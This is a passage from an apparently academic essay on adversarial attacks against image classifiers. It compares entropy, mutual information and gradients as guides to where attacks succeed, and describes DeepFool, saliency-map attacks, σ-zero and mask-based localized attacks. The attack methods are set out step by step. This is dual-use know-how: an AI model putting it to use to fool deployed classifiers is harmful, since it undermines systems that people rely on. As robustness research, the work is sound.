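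The approximation is also less accurate when disagreement is strong. For the two confident pairs in the table, both formulas give 0.480, but the true value is 0.637. Toure and Stephens recommend checking the skewness of the probabilities, which determines the next term of the expansion, and treating the result with caution if that term is more than 0.3 times the variance term. This check misses the case above because a symmetrical split has no skewness.

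Their formula is a sum over classes, so each term measures how much of the disagreement concerns one class, which the total does not show. They developed it for medical screening, where confusing two harmless grades of eye disease matters less than missing a severe one. It might also help an attacker who wants a particular wrong label, by showing whether the networks disagree about that label or another one, but Toure and Stephens did not test this.

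Variance is popular partly because it is easier to optimize. Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019), in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to choose which units of a network to switch off to minimize uncertainty about clean images. Mutual information was hard to minimize directly, with many local solutions, so they used Smith and Gal's expansion to replace it with the variance of the outputs.

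### Digits between digits

To test whether mutual information distinguishes ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones, Smith and Gal gradually turned one digit into another. They used MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and a classifier with dropout.

They made the transition in two ways. The first blends the pixels, which lays one digit over the other and produces images unlike anything in MNIST. The second uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers, called its latent representation, and rebuilds the image from them. Moving gradually from one digit's numbers to the other's produces plausible handwritten shapes, some of which could be read as either digit.

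Entropy rose along both paths wherever the digit became ambiguous. Mutual information peaked clearly in the middle of the pixel blend but stayed roughly constant along the latent path. The same pattern held for the images halfway between 3,000 random pairs of digits, where mutual information, but not entropy, separated the pixel blends from the latent-path images.

This is good evidence that mutual information can do what Smith and Gal want from it, at least for simple images. It depends on the assumption that the autoencoder's images really do resemble the training data. The halfway blends also differ enormously from the original digits, with some pixels changing by about half the brightness range, whereas a typical attack may change each pixel by only 8/255. So the experiment shows that mutual information responds to a crude departure from the training data, and leaves open whether it responds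 to a subtle one. (On the photographs of cats and dogs it did distinguish adversarial images from ordinary ones better than entropy.)

### Confident holes far from the data

Smith and Gal then mapped the classifier's uncertainty. They trained an autoencoder that compresses each digit into two numbers, so that every image becomes a point on a plane. For each point, they rebuilt the corresponding image, ran the classifier on it with dropout, and recorded the entropy and the mutual information.

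The training digits formed clusters near the centre. Between the clusters, where the images looked like ambiguous digits, entropy was high and mutual information was low, as the theory predicts. Farther out, mutual information was low in some places, although it should have been high everywhere. In some of these places, the classifier was very confident about nonsense images, such as a shapeless one it classified as a 2. In others, entropy was high, so it was the better sign that the image was unfamiliar.

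Smith and Gal attribute the holes to dropout. Many quite different settings of network parameters may fit the training data, and they tend to form separate groups. Dropout only makes small variations on one trained network, so the resulting networks probably all belong to the same group and can share the same unfounded confidence.

If this is right, versions from several groups should disagree more in the holes. Smith and Gal trained several dropout networks from different random starting points and pooled all their runs. Even a small ensemble removed some of the holes, though they judged this by looking at the map, without measuring it. They also warn that pooling represents the plausible parameters correctly only if those parameters form separate groups that are about equally likely, and training reaches each group equally often.

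An attacker who looks for high mutual information would avoid the holes, where it is low. This is a serious problem because the model is confident about nonsense there, which makes the holes excellent destinations for an attack. Smith and Gal suggest that future attacks could exploit them. The map also covers only images that the autoencoder can produce, which form a two-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space. Most changes to a digit lead off this surface, so the map doesn't cover them.

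### Whether mutual information measures ignorance

Predictive entropy is the sum of expected entropy and mutual information. This is a mathematical identity, but researchers dispute whether expected entropy should be called aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information epistemic uncertainty. A recent survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), still describes the split as standard for active learning and for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

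Wimmer and colleagues list properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty ought to have and show that mutual information lacks several of them. One is that the measure should be greatest under complete ignorance, which is usually represented by supposing that the plausible versions of the classifier give the digit 1 every probability from 0 to 1 equally often. The mutual information is then only 0.193 nats, out of a predictive entropy of 0.693. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.693 when half the versions are certain that the image is a 1 and half are certain that it is a 7, although in that case the model has already learned that the image isn't ambiguous. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information is "more a measure of divergence or conflict than of ignorance".

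This affects attackers too. A randomly chosen version from either group has an even chance of predicting the wrong digit, yet mutual information is more than three times as high for the second group. Mutual information therefore does not rank images by how likely the network is to misclassify them.

Another of their objections is weaker. They argue that the measure should depend on how widely the versions' probabilities are spread and not on where the spread is centred. They report a mutual information of 0.04 bits for probabilities spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.08 bits for probabilities spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85. Integrating the formula gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits (0.027 and 0.030 nats), so mutual information does depend on the centre, but in this example the two values differ by only about a tenth.

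Wimmer and colleagues also doubt that the two parts can simply add up. Expected entropy is the model's estimate of an image's ambiguity, and the model may have little information to base it on. Even when the model has none, the formula still assigns the image a definite amount of aleatoric uncertainty (0.5 nats in the example of complete ignorance).

Their experiments support this doubt. They trained deep ensembles and other models on growing shares of two image collections, from 1% to 100%. More data should reduce the epistemic part and leave the aleatoric part unchanged, but the estimate of the aleatoric part also fell in three of the four cases. In another experiment, they shrank the images to three by three pixels. Accuracy collapsed and the aleatoric part rose, but in most cases mutual information hardly changed, although Wimmer and colleagues had expected it to rise somewhat.

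The split also depended on the estimation method. In one experiment, models trained to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones were shown irregular polygons. With a deep ensemble, both kinds of uncertainty increased. With a Laplace approximation, which samples parameters from a bell-shaped distribution around one trained network, almost all the increase was epistemic, and total uncertainty was about five times the ensemble's. An attacker who switches methods may therefore get a very different picture of where the model's epistemic uncertainty is high.

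### Replies and rival measures

Kirsch defends mutual information on practical grounds. He argues that epistemic uncertainty is centrally about how far additional data could reduce the uncertainty of a prediction, and that mutual information measures this directly if training responds to new data in an approximately Bayesian way. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) takes a position between Kirsch and the critics, treating mutual information as an imperfect estimator of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. In its experiments, mutual information often estimated this reduction less accurately than entropy did, but it was still better for choosing training examples.

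Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, found less support for mutual information. In one of their active-learning experiments, the program started with 20 labelled MNIST digits and requested five more labels at a time. Mutual information and entropy did equally well, but entropy did better on Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of small clothing pictures. The data may explain the difference from the results of Houlsby and colleagues, who saw the clearest advantage for mutual information on a dataset with deliberate noise.

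Schweighofer and colleagues also explain why no single measure suits every purpose. Ideally, one would compare the prediction with that of the true model, which generated the data. Because the true model is unknown, defining a practical measure requires choosing which model makes the prediction and what replaces the true one. Each could be a single network, the average of many networks, or networks drawn at random from the plausible ones, which gives nine measures. In mutual information, a randomly drawn network makes the prediction and the average replaces the true model.

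An attacker usually faces one fixed network, so another of the nine measures suits him better. It compares that network's prediction with the prediction of each plausible network and averages the differences, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical predictions and has no upper limit. If the fixed network gives the label 1 a probability of 0.99 and two of the four plausible networks give it 0.01, the result is 2.25 nats. For the ambiguous image, where all the networks give 0.5, the result is zero.

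Schweighofer and colleagues found that this measure was the best of the nine at identifying a single network's errors on ordinary images, but only by a small margin. In a related test, they let a network decline to answer up to half of the images, starting with the most uncertain, and averaged its accuracy over the rest. The score was 88.23 with this measure and 88.12 with either entropy or mutual information, compared with a baseline of 79.67. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty therefore made very little difference in finding images that the network already gets wrong.

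Variance provides another alternative. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) splits the uncertainty about each class as follows:

$$\mu_k(1 - \mu_k) = \mathbb{E}\left[p_k(1 - p_k)\right] + \mathrm{Var}[p_k]$$

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the variance is the epistemic part. This split satisfies the properties that mutual information violates. For instance, shifting every probability by the same amount does not change the variance. But Toure and Stephens point out that the same property makes variance nearly insensitive to unlikely classes, because it gives no extra weight to differences between small probabilities. Any measure that doesn't depend on the average probability has this limitation.

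Changing the formula may not be enough. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested a wide range of methods on ImageNet and found none that gave separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in practice. *An Isotropic Approach* cites 2025 work by Tomov and colleagues in which existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty became nearly useless once the data were substantially ambiguous, which is when mutual information is supposed to be better than entropy.

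Toure and Stephens cite a 2026 proof by de Jong and colleagues that valid estimates of the two uncertainties must be correlated. A better test is therefore whether the epistemic estimate stays the same when only the ambiguity changes. Toure and Stephens tested this by adding wrong labels to the training data. Their variance formula changed less than exact mutual information when they trained the whole network with Bayesian methods, but both measures did much worse when they started from a network already trained on other data. Across their experiments, how they obtained the versions of the network mattered at least as much as which formula they applied to them.

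### Large models disagree less

Another problem, which Kirsch calls epistemic uncertainty collapse, is that mutual information shrinks as models grow, even on data unlike anything in the training set. The four networks in the table show how this can happen. If we combine them into two pairs, each with one network confident of a 1 and one confident of a 7, both pairs predict 0.5, so the mutual information between the pairs is zero. The disagreement of 0.637 nats still exists inside the pairs, but comparing the pairs' predictions cannot reveal it.

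Kirsch observed the same effect with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. He compared them individually, then as 12 pairs, and so on up to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them fell on photographs of house numbers, which were not in the classifiers' training data. Mutual information also became somewhat less useful for telling the house numbers from ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

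Kirsch suspects that something similar happens inside a single large network, whose many units may behave like an ensemble whose disagreements average out. In ensembles of ten simple networks trained on MNIST, mutual information fell as the networks became wider, although their accuracy barely changed. To look for hidden disagreement, he took one wide network and searched for ten different subsets of its connections that could each classify digits on their own. Together, these ten smaller networks recovered nearly all the mutual information of an ensemble of ten full networks. He regards this as consistent with his explanation but not as proof of it.

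Christensen and colleagues offer a partial explanation that requires no hidden ensembles. Larger networks tend to make more confident predictions, and a small ensemble of confident networks can't produce much mutual information relative to its entropy. Suppose five networks give a 7 an average probability of 0.02, so that the predictive entropy is 0.098 nats. The mutual information is greatest when four networks give a 7 a probability of 0 and the fifth gives it 0.1, but it is still only 0.033. The other 0.065 counts as aleatoric uncertainty, whether or not the image is ambiguous. With ten networks, mutual information can reach 0.048. With 50, it can account for the whole 0.098, because one network can give a 7 a probability of 1 while the other 49 give it 0.

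Christensen and colleagues proved that such arrangements give the highest possible mutual information when there are two classes. For more than two, they conjecture that the same holds, based on simulations. Their experiments agree with the theory. Mutual information's share of the total grew as they added networks to an ensemble and fell as they made the networks larger, to about 20% for the largest.

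An attacker can tolerate low values if they still rank inputs informatively, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Although mutual information fell in Kirsch's wider MNIST networks, it became slightly better at distinguishing digits from pictures of clothing. Christensen and colleagues also found that their larger networks were better at recognizing images from classes left out of the training data. However, expected entropy, which is supposed to measure only ambiguity, often did this better than mutual information.

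## The case for following gradients instead of uncertainty

Entropy and mutual information both describe how unsure a prediction is. But an attacker needs to know how much the prediction will move when he changes a particular part of the input. The gradient, which he can compute, measures this directly, so on this view uncertainty is at best an indirect clue. For example, if the gradient of a score with respect to one pixel is 3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03.

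The gradient takes only about three times as much computation as entropy. Entropy needs one forward pass, and the gradient also needs a backward pass, which *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) counts as two forward passes. Attacks such as projected gradient descent already compute the gradient at every step.

### The distance to the decision boundary

Take a linear classifier that distinguishes 1s from 7s. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score $z$, and predicts a 1 if the score is positive. The weights $w$ are the gradient of the score. To change a predicted 1 into a 7, the attacker has to bring the score down to zero. If he may change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, he does best to darken the pixels with positive weights and brighten those with negative ones. Each pixel then lowers the score by $\varepsilon$ times the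 size of its weight, so the attacker reaches the boundary when $\varepsilon$ is

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{|z|}{\lVert w \rVert_1}$$

The numerator is the margin and the denominator is the gradient norm, here the sum of the absolute weights. If the budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length instead, the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) bases its attack on this kind of formula.

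Entropy reflects only the numerator, because the classifier computes its probabilities from the score alone. In a truly linear classifier this does no harm. The gradient is the same for every image, so the image with the highest entropy is also the closest to the boundary. A neural network is only approximately linear around each image, and its gradient varies from one image to the next. Suppose a network behaves like a different linear classifier around each of two images, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

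| Image | Score | Probability of a 1 | Entropy (nats) | Gradient norm | Change needed in every pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.674 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Confident | 2 | 0.88 | 0.365 | 20 | 0.1 |

The confident image is four times easier to change because its score is twenty times as sensitive to the pixels. The uncertain image would be the easier target only if the confident image's gradient norm were below 5. Entropy is therefore a good guide only when gradient norms are similar.

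With more than two classes, it is also possible that the rival with the smallest margin does not have the nearest boundary. Suppose a classifier labels an image as a 4, and the score for 4 is 1 higher than the score for 9 and 3 higher than the score for 7. If the gradients of these two gaps have norms of 5 and 30, the attacker needs a change of 0.2 to reach 9 but only 0.1 to reach 7. DeepFool divides each rival's gap by its gradient norm and moves towards the nearest boundary. Because the network is not linear, DeepFool recomputes the gradients and repeats the step until the label changes.

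On the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet, DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.19% of the size of the image, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. The comparison somewhat favors DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method used the same strength for every image, high enough to fool the classifier on 90% of them. It also spread each perturbation evenly over the pixels instead of minimizing its overall size, which the comparison measured.

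Maag and Fischer also give the full ratio for a linear model, but their weights for segmentation use only margins or entropy, not the gradient norm. The reason may be practical, since computing the norm would take a separate backward pass for each of the 524,288 predictions in a street scene.

The gradient also predicts how much damage a small attack will do. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, start from the approximation that an attack of size $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by

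$$\varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert$$

where the norm is again the sum of absolute values if the budget limits each pixel. In their experiments, a network's average gradient norm and its vulnerability had a one-to-one relationship. They also found that continuing to train a network after its training loss had reached its minimum could improve its accuracy on new images while severely damaging its robustness. So a network can get better at its task and become easier to attack. These results compare whole networks, though, and don't directly test whether gradients pick out the weakest part of an image.

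### Two regions of one image

The same arithmetic applies within an image. A second image, also with a score of 2, is divided into two regions. Region A contributes 0.2 to the score, and its weights have a norm of 1. Region B contributes 1.8, and its weights have a norm of 20.

An attacker who changes only region B needs to change each of its pixels by 2/20, or 0.1 (assuming they can all change that much without leaving the allowed range). If he changes only region A, he needs to change each pixel by 2/1, or 2, which is twice the whole range from black to white. Even if he sets every pixel in A to the value that lowers the score most, the score stays at 1 or above, so no attack on A alone can succeed.

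The entropy is 0.365 nats whichever region he chooses. It is computed from the prediction for the whole image, so it gives no reason to choose B over A.

A region's contribution to the score is also a poor guide, because an attack depends on how much changing the region can move the score. If A contributed 1.8 and B only 0.2, attacking B would still take a change of 0.1, because the attacker has to overcome the total score of 2 and B's weights still have a norm of 20.

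The best region also depends on the budget. An attacker who may change only a few pixels, but by any amount, needs the pixels with the largest individual effects. A small region with a few very influential pixels may then be a better target than a large one with a higher total norm.

### From saliency maps to sparse attacks

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) developed an early attack that uses derivatives to choose which pixels to change, described in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. They illustrated the idea with a tiny network meant to round two numbers to 0 or 1 and return 1 only if both round to 1. For the inputs 1 and 0.37 it gave 0.11, close to the correct answer of 0. For 1 and 0.43 it gave 0.95, although 0.43 also rounds to 0. The derivative with respect to the second input has a sharp peak near these values and is small near 0, so an attacker can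 use it to find where a small change will have a large effect.

For an image classifier, their attack computes the derivative of each class's output $F_j$ with respect to each pixel. To make the network choose a target class $t$, it then gives pixel $i$ a saliency of

$$S_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\sum_{j \neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

provided that brightening the pixel raises the target class and lowers the other classes in total. Otherwise the saliency is zero.

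Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack searches for pairs. Papernot and colleagues give an example in which one pixel raises the target by 5 but also raises the others by 0.1, and another lowers the target by 0.5 but lowers the others by 6. Neither qualifies alone, but together they raise the target by 4.5 and lower the others by 5.9. The attack sets the best pair to full brightness, recomputes the derivatives and repeats until the network predicts the target class or the attack has used up its budget.

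They tried to turn 30,000 MNIST digits into each of the nine other digits. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of cases, and the successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked only 64.7% of the time.

The experiment also partly supports the case for uncertainty. Some digits were harder to attack than others, and the extra effort went into moving the image out of its original class. Papernot and colleagues connect this with the network's greater confidence in some classes. The distance formula predicts this, since a larger margin means a larger distance if the gradient norm stays the same.

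Searching for pairs becomes impractical for larger images. An MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values and over 11 billion pairs. Finding the smallest set of values to change is also NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, avoid the search by letting the attack change every value at first and then removing the changes it doesn't need. The number of changed values has no useful gradient, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value changes at all. They replace it with a smooth approximation:

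$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to value $i$ and $\sigma$ is 0.001. A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.01 as 0.09, and no change as 0. At each step, the attack does the following:

- It computes the gradient of the sum of two terms, a loss based on the score gap and the approximate count divided by the number of values in the image.
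- It moves the perturbation against this gradient and keeps every brightness value within its valid range.
- It resets to zero every change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3.
- It raises the threshold if the network is now wrong, to get rid of more changes, and lowers it if the network is still right.

The attack keeps the successful perturbation with the fewest changes. The gradient and the threshold together determine where those changes go, so the attack never computes a separate map of where to attack. Without the threshold, it spreads small changes over the whole image.

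On a standard ImageNet classifier, σ-zero needed to change a median of five brightness values. On a more robust one it needed 23. The next best attack on the robust classifier, which started from an image the network already misclassified, needed 31 and took about 30 times as long. With a limit of 100 values, σ-zero succeeded on 99.7% of images for the standard classifier and 78.8% for the robust one. Sparse-RS, which changes pixels at random and keeps the changes that help, succeeded on 89.3% and 45.9%.

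Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero beat the attacks with a fixed limit in 17 of 18 comparisons, losing only to a gradient-based attack on one model. However, their results show Sparse-RS slightly ahead on one MNIST model, by 98.92% to 98.11% with a limit of 24 values. A search without gradients can therefore sometimes match a good gradient attack.

Attack papers often compare methods under different conditions. To make the comparison fairer, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of gradient attacks with the same limit on forward and backward passes. The σ-zero paper reports that σ-zero clearly outperformed the competing attacks of its kind in this benchmark, although the two papers share several authors.

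The result also depends on the budget. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* limits the number of changed pixels rather than brightness values, so changing all three colours of a pixel counts as one change. On a group of robust CIFAR-10 models, σ-zero and another gradient attack left the models correctly classifying 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images as a combination of three attacks that included Sparse-RS did. One reason the paper gives is that σ-zero tries to minimize the number of changes rather than succeed within a fixed limit.

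### When a pixel changes completely

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but sparse attacks may turn a black pixel white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* derives a bound on the resulting error. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most $\lambda$ as the pixel changes by $v$, the predicted effect on the margin is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v \rVert_2^2$$

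The effect predicted from the gradient grows in proportion to the change, but the bound on the prediction's error grows with the square of the change. Reducing a change from the full brightness range to 8/255 makes the predicted effect about 32 times smaller and the error bound about 1,000 times smaller. This explains why gradients can work well for attacks that change every pixel slightly but be unreliable for attacks that change a few pixels completely.

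To measure the problem, the paper stopped attacks partway through and compared the predicted effect of changing each further pixel with the true effect. At one such stage, the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 models and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet models. On two of the ImageNet models, changes to the 0.1% of pixels with the largest predicted effects were predicted to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but they raised it by 0.02 to 0.05, which made the correct prediction safer.

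The gradient was more useful for deciding which changes to undo than which to add. On the four robust ImageNet models, the rank correlation between the predicted and true effect of restoring a pixel was 0.63 to 0.65, whereas for adding a pixel it was no higher than 0.12. The sign of the gradient also helped to choose a new pixel's colour. On the robust CIFAR-10 models, it gave the best of the eight extreme colours in 26 to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance.

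The paper's own attack therefore uses the gradient only to suggest changes. It draws pixels at random, mildly favouring those with large predicted effects. A pixel one standard deviation above the average is 1.28 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. The attack then runs the network and keeps a change only if the true loss improves. Without this check, the share of images still classified correctly was 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points higher.

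A simplified calculation in the paper shows why checking each change matters so much. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels, 50 of which are helpful to the attacker. He may change 20 pixels, and at least ten of those must be helpful. If the gradient is uninformative and he accepts every change, he will succeed about once in 70 million steps. If he swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only the swaps that help, he needs about 300 steps.

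This check requires no measure of uncertainty. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) went further and attacked networks without computing gradients. Its attack changes a few pixels, observes how the probability of the true label changes, and continues the search near the most influential pixels. On ImageNet it changed only about 0.5% of the pixels on average, and the pixels it found tended to have large gradients. The case for gradients is therefore a case for measuring the model's response, which a gradient usually does most efficiently.

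### What the gradient leaves out

Defenders of uncertainty measures can reply that gradients sometimes vanish. Suppose the classifier of 1s and 7s gives an image a score of 20, with a gradient norm of 400. A change of 0.05 in every pixel is enough to reach the boundary. But the predicted probability that the image is a 1 is so close to 100% that the slope of the loss with respect to the score is only about −0.000000002. 32-bit arithmetic may round this to zero, and projected gradient descent will then leave the image unchanged.

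The attacker can avoid this by following the gradient of the score instead of the loss, as σ-zero does. Papernot and colleagues likewise took their derivatives from the layer before the probabilities. Entropy would not have helped, because it is almost zero for this image. An attacker who ranks images by entropy would put this one last, and the gradient of the entropy nearly vanishes as well.

Some defences deliberately hide or distort gradients. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cite 2018 work in which Athalye and colleagues defeated such defences by replacing the missing gradients with approximations. But the problem persists in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, which examined two networks whose training had included attacks by sparse projected gradient descent. That attack left 75 to 84% of images correctly classified, while Sparse-RS, a random search that checks the loss and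 doesn't use gradients, left only 35 to 61%. This is good evidence against trusting gradients blindly, but Sparse-RS isn't guided by entropy either.

Gradients are also harder to use on stochastic models. If a network switches off random units every time it runs, the gradient differs from run to run. For one pixel it might be 3 in half the runs and −1 in the other half. Brightening the pixel would then raise the score on average, but an attacker who relied on a single run might darken it. The attacker has to average many gradients, much as estimating mutual information with Monte Carlo dropout requires averaging many predictions, so the gradient loses much of its computational advantage.

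A gradient also describes only one model, so an attacker who wants to fool two networks has to take gradients from both. Suppose a second network gives our divided image the same score of 2 but has a gradient norm of 20 in region A and 1 in region B. An attacker who knows only the first network changes region B by 0.1, which brings that network to its boundary but lowers the second network's score only to 1.9.

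He could not detect this from ensemble disagreement. Both networks give the image a probability of 0.88, so their mutual information is zero, even though they depend on different parts of the image. Measures based on the networks' predictions can miss differences in how those predictions would change if the image were altered.

A large gradient does not show why a region is weak. The classifier's score may respond strongly to the top bar of a 7 because the bar distinguishes a 7 from a 1. It may also respond strongly to a corner that is black in every training image. If the network's first layer has a separate weight for each pixel, ordinary training never adjusts the weights for that corner, because each adjustment is proportional to the pixel's value, which is always zero. The weights keep their random starting values unless something such as a penalty on large weights shrinks them.

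An attacker can exploit either region without knowing why it is vulnerable. Someone repairing the network needs to know why, because training images with marks in the corner would help with the corner but not with the bar. Epistemic uncertainty is meant to identify gaps in the training data like the one in the corner. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient norms differed strikingly between training images and new ones, which hints that gradients and epistemic uncertainty are related. They suggest that a network may return to the gradients it had before training when an input is far from its training data.

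## Whether uncertainty can be assigned to one region of an input

A gap in the training data, such as a corner that is black in every training image, would be a natural place to attack. To find it, an attacker needs a map of how much each part of the image contributes to the model's uncertainty. The classifier gives only one uncertainty value per image, so the map depends on a rule for dividing that value among the pixels. Dia and colleagues use one rule to choose where to attack. Other researchers have devised rules to explain to users why a model is uncertain, an approach they call uncertainty attribution. Different rules can select opposite regions of the same image.

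### How a localized uncertainty attack chooses pixels

Dia and colleagues train a second network, the mask network, to choose which pixels to attack. The training repeats the following steps:

- The mask network takes an image $x$ and gives each of its brightness values a probability of being selected.
- The program uses these probabilities to draw a mask $\omega$, with a 1 for each selected value and a 0 for each of the others.
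- It sets all the unselected values to zero and estimates the classifier's uncertainty about the resulting image, $\omega \odot x$.
- It goes back to the original image and attacks it with 100 steps of projected gradient descent, changing only the selected values.
- It adjusts the mask network to increase the uncertainty and the damage done by the attack while selecting fewer values.

(A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so during training they use a smooth approximation that allows values in between.)

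The mask network learns to maximize the sum of three terms:

$$U_e(\omega \odot x) + \max_{x'} L_{\mathrm{adv}}(x', y) - \lambda\,\lVert \omega \rVert_1$$

Here $U_e$ is the uncertainty of the masked image. The attack loss $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ grows as the altered image $x'$ moves the classifier away from the true label $y$. The last term is a sparsity penalty that adds $\lambda$ for every selected value.

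The penalty discourages masks that select everything, but an empty mask incurs no penalty, even though Dia and colleagues want to prevent both. Only the attack loss reliably discourages an empty mask, because an attack that can't change anything does no damage.

The paper introduces entropy as its proxy for uncertainty, but the $U_e$ in its objective is mutual information, so its results are not direct evidence for or against entropy as a guide.

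### A stand-in for several networks

An ordinary classifier has a mutual information of zero, so the uncertainty term would have no effect. Dia and colleagues therefore train a small surrogate network that produces varied predictions. It takes the numbers in the classifier's penultimate layer, the last one before the scores, and predicts a standard deviation for each. The program adds Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise of that size to the numbers and converts the result into probabilities. Repeating this gives several predictive distributions, and the program computes the mutual information as if they came from different versions of the model.

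This probably does not measure ignorance about the classifier's parameters, because the noise changes the image's features, not the parameters. Noise in the features has the same effect on the scores as noise in the constants that the final layer adds, but it probably does not represent ignorance about those constants either. The training data leave each constant equally uncertain for every image, whereas the surrogate sets a different amount of noise for each image. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that predict a variance for each input as a way to capture aleatoric uncertainty, not epistemic.

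The surrogate also can't detect anything unfamiliar that the classifier has discarded. If a shapeless blot and a clear 2 produce the same numbers in the penultimate layer, the surrogate gives them the same noise and therefore the same uncertainty.

The training method raises another doubt. In the published algorithm, the surrogate learns to maximize the logarithm of the true label's probability, summed over the noisy samples. The effect of noise on this loss is easy to calculate for two classes. Suppose the noise either raises or lowers the gap between the true label's score and its rival's by 1, with equal probability:

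| Score gap | Loss without noise | Average loss with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (confidently right) | 0.127 | 0.181 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.693 | 0.813 |
| −2 (confidently wrong) | 2.127 | 2.181 |

Noise increases the average loss in every case, because the loss curve bends upwards everywhere. Training on this loss alone would therefore push the noise towards zero for all images, most strongly for undecided ones. Any noise that remains depends on when training stops and on the design of the surrogate. If the loss were instead the logarithm of the average probability, noise would reduce the loss for the confidently wrong image from 2.127 to 1.844, so training would push the surrogate towards large noise for such images.

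Dia and colleagues tested the surrogate on MNIST digits with LeNet5, a small image classifier, and compared it with a mean-field network, a Bayesian neural network that gives each parameter its own independent bell-shaped distribution. On new digits and adversarial versions of them, the surrogate's probabilities and entropies were similar to the mean-field network's. The surrogate's predictions were also much closer to the mean-field network's than the original LeNet5's were.

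This shows that the noise did not vanish in practice. But the check compared predictive distributions, while the attack uses mutual information, which can be high or zero for the same predictive distribution, as the earlier example of the four networks showed. The check also used complete digits, whereas the attack relies on the surrogate's uncertainty about digits with parts set to zero.

### Keeping a region or removing it

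The masking step has a problem even if the uncertainty estimate is perfect, as the linear two-region image shows. Region A contributes 0.2 to the score and has a gradient norm of 1, while region B contributes 1.8 and has a gradient norm of 20. Only an attack on B can flip the prediction.

Dia and colleagues measure the uncertainty of the part they keep. If the attacker keeps only A and sets B to zero, the score is 0.2 and the entropy is 0.688 nats. If he keeps only B, the score is 1.8 and the entropy is 0.408. Choosing the part with the highest uncertainty therefore selects A, the region that cannot flip the prediction. (A single network has no mutual information, so the example uses entropy.)

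Another common rule is to remove a region and see how much the entropy rises from its original value of 0.365. This rule selects B:

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy when the attacker keeps only this region | 0.688 | 0.408 |
| Rise in entropy when he removes this region | 0.043 | 0.323 |
| Fall in the score when he attacks this region with a budget of 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.627 |

The two rules must disagree whenever an image has only two regions, because keeping one is the same as removing the other. This holds for both entropy and mutual information. With many regions the rules can agree, but there is no general reason why they should.

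Removal picks the right region here only because B both contributes most to the score and is most sensitive to changes. Suppose A contributes 0.9 and B only 0.2, with the same gradient norms. Removing A now leaves an entropy of 0.688, and removing B leaves 0.601, so the removal rule selects A. But an attack on A still can't flip the prediction, while an attack on B can flip it by changing each pixel by only 0.055. Neither rule measures how sensitive a region is to small changes.

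The attack loss in Dia and colleagues' objective can correct the mistake, because it does measure the effect of small changes. Whether it does depends on its scale. Their experiments used a loss based on the gap between the scores. In the original example, with a budget of 8/255, this loss favours B by 0.596, more than enough to outweigh the 0.280 by which entropy favours A. If the loss were minus the logarithm of the true label's probability, it would favour B by only 0.095, and the combined objective would choose the wrong region. (Both calculations assume that the regions are the same size, so that the sparsity penalty cancels out.)

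In this example, the uncertainty term therefore works against the attack loss. It might be more helpful in a real network, but showing this would require training the mask network without the term and comparing the results. Dia and colleagues instead compared their masks with random ones, which removes the influence of all three terms at once.

### A masked image is an unfamiliar image

In the linear example, setting a region to zero only removes its contribution. A real classifier can also respond to the black area itself. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm and showed it to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Depending on which parts they covered, the network classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. Its predictions seemed to depend on the pattern of black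 squares and not on the rest of the photograph.

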